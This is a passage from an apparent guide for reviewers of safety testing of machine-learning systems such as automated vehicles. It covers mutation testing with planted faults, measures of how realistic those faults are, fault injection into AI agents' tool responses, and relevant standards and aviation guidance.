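Testers can plant a fault in a network by changing the data or the training program and then training a new network. They can also directly change the weights, neurons or layers of a trained network.

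If the delivery team removes every image of a wheelchair user from the training data and retrains, it knows what the new network should be bad at. A suite that can't distinguish the new network from the original probably doesn't test the network properly on wheelchair users. If the team instead shuffles 1% of the weights, it doesn't know which people the network will miss, if any, so a suite that detects the change may only have detected a generally worse network.

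Panichella and Liem add that some random changes don't resemble mistakes that training could make. For example, a training program follows a fixed procedure and won't duplicate a layer partway through. The size of a change is also hard to judge, because one neuron may matter far more than another. They also object to planting faults in training data, because the data act as tests that the network must pass during training. Changing the data therefore alters the tests rather than the program. This objection matters for the theory of mutation testing, but a reviewer can still learn from the wheelchair example.

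Random variation in training creates another difficulty. Two networks trained on the same data can give different answers, so one different answer doesn't prove that a test has detected the fault. Researchers therefore train several pairs of original and altered networks and calculate, for each test,

killing probability = pairs in which only the original network is right ÷ all pairs

The probability that the first network in a pair is right and the second is wrong can be well above zero even without a planted fault. Suppose any network has a 30% chance of failing to learn to recognise a child in one difficult image. If the team trains pairs of networks without planting a fault in either, the first will be right and the second wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs. The team needs these fault-free pairs as a control to interpret its results.

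*DeepMetis* (2021) describes a different check, which compares 20 accuracies measured on the original and altered models. If the team used this check, it would have to measure accuracy separately for each kind of person, because if wheelchair users appear in 0.5% of the images, a network that misses all of them loses at most half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared planted faults with 86 real ones. They used two measures:

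coupling = Σ min(planted, real) ÷ Σ planted

overlap = Σ min(planted, real) ÷ Σ max(planted, real)

Here "planted" and "real" are the probabilities that a test kills the planted fault and the real fault, and the sums are over all tests. The next table gives an invented example.

| Test | Planted fault | Real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Adult in a dark coat | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Child behind a van | 0.6 | 0.2 |
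| Wheelchair user | 0 | 1.0 |

Coupling is 0.8/1.6, or 50%, and overlap is 0.8/2.6, or 31%. A suite could omit the wheelchair test, the only one that always exposes the real fault, and still detect the planted fault every time.

In the experiments, faults planted before training resembled real faults more closely than faults planted after training did. For most kinds of fault planted before training, median coupling was above 50%, with a maximum of about 60%. Median overlap was only about 15% to 25%. Faults planted after training had a median coupling of about 50% at best and a median overlap below 20%. A high mutation score is therefore weak evidence that a suite would catch most real faults in a network. The study also provides little evidence about missing situations, because 67 of the 86 real faults were in the training program, such as an unsuitable learning rate, and coupling was lower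 for the 19 faults in training data.

The more realistic method is slow. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which creating and analysing such mutants for one small digit-recognition network took more than 123 hours. The paper proposes keeping only the kinds of fault that are hard to detect and resemble real faults. This reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while preserving typical levels of difficulty and realism. Both criteria are necessary because a change that does almost nothing is also hard to detect.

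For most reviews, a few faults planted in messages or training data will be more informative than thousands of random changes to weights, because the reviewer can explain what each planted fault means. Faults in messages also require no retraining.

Planted faults can also show how well the system itself copes with faults, and Tian and colleagues used them this way with simulated robots. As a control, they ran 1,600 tests in which the planted change had no effect, and their oracle reported no safety violations caused by a fault. A reviewer should ask for the same control, since an oracle that raises false alarms will seem to detect every fault.

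Tian and colleagues' systematic method covered 74 combinations, and random selection among valid tests covered only 59 to 63 of them. But random selection found 39 distinct patterns of failure, compared with 27 for the systematic method. The systematic method is better for showing what the team has tried, but the team should also run some random tests.

Testers can plant faults in the responses that an AI agent's tools return. *AgentCheck* (2026) did this with 12 kinds of fault and five agent configurations. The agents passed 77% of the tests overall. They passed 92% when the fault affected a tool's execution or security, but only 48% when it affected the quality of the returned data. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, which is far behind current ones, so newer agents may do better. The gap is still a reason for reviewers to ask for results by type of fault, since an office agent that handles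 a crashed database well may still act on a wrong address.

### What standards and guidance ask for

Published guidance supports many of the ten questions but leaves much of the detail to the reviewer. The closest match is ISO 34505, which covers the evaluation of test scenarios for automated vehicles. According to the scope published by BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard defines what a test case must include, such as an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. It also describes how to evaluate test cases by frequency, criticality and complexity, and assess their coverage of the requirements and the operating domain. This corresponds to the questions about denominators and tracing. The scope does not mention planted faults or the independence of test data.

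Other guidance centres on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components, takes this approach. According to Zhou, it includes hazard analysis, plans for managing data, and evidence that the component works reliably in the relevant conditions. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles.

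With a safety case, the reviewer can ask which claim each test result supports. The delivery team's 99.9% pass rate might support the claim that the vehicle rarely hits people in the simulated traffic, but the claim that it stops for people who step out from behind vans needs its own tests.

Sahu and Carlan (2024) note in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data. They call a test set "good" if it exposes defects and "adequate" if it exposes defects from every safety-critical class the team has identified. They add that ISO 21448 requires data that represent the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

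In 2021, the European aviation regulator EASA proposed moving the focus of assurance to the "correctness and completeness/representativeness of the data" and to the learning process, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of its AI guidance, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and operations where no human user may be present. EASA sets objectives but doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Two teams could therefore meet the same objective with very different tests.

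A joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the target in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes functions above assurance level C, so it offers no route to approval at the two most critical levels, where conventional flight software needs branch coverage or MC/DC. The exclusion seems sensible while nobody has an equivalent measure for networks.

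The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although it covers work that ended in September 2024.

### Whether checklists reward paperwork

A checklist can encourage teams to produce documents instead of safer vehicles. The delivery team could answer every question by writing a reason for each exclusion, linking each hazard to some test, and having a manager sign the list of factors, but its vehicle would still fail to stop for people on wet nights.

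The reviewer can make this harder by choosing some of the evidence. For example, the reviewer might pick 20 links between hazards and tests at random, open the logs, and check whether each dangerous state really arose. If one link in ten is false, the chance of finding at least one false link is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The reviewer can also choose the planted faults and keep them secret until the tests have run. If the team chooses them, it may pick faults it knows the suite will catch.

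The reviewer should also consider the delivery team's incentives. Sahu and Carlan expect good new tests to lower a system's measured performance at first, because they reach situations the system handles badly. In their two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, performance fell on the enlarged test sets. Mislabelled images would also lower performance, so a fall doesn't prove that the new tests are good. But if the reviewer judges the team by its pass rate, the team will have a reason not to add tests on wet nights. The reviewer should give the team credit for finding those failures and withhold approval until it has fixed them.

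A small team may not be able to produce evidence for all ten questions at once. It should start with the dummy-driver replay, the results for each dangerous state, and a few secretly planted faults, because the team can't provide this evidence without running tests.
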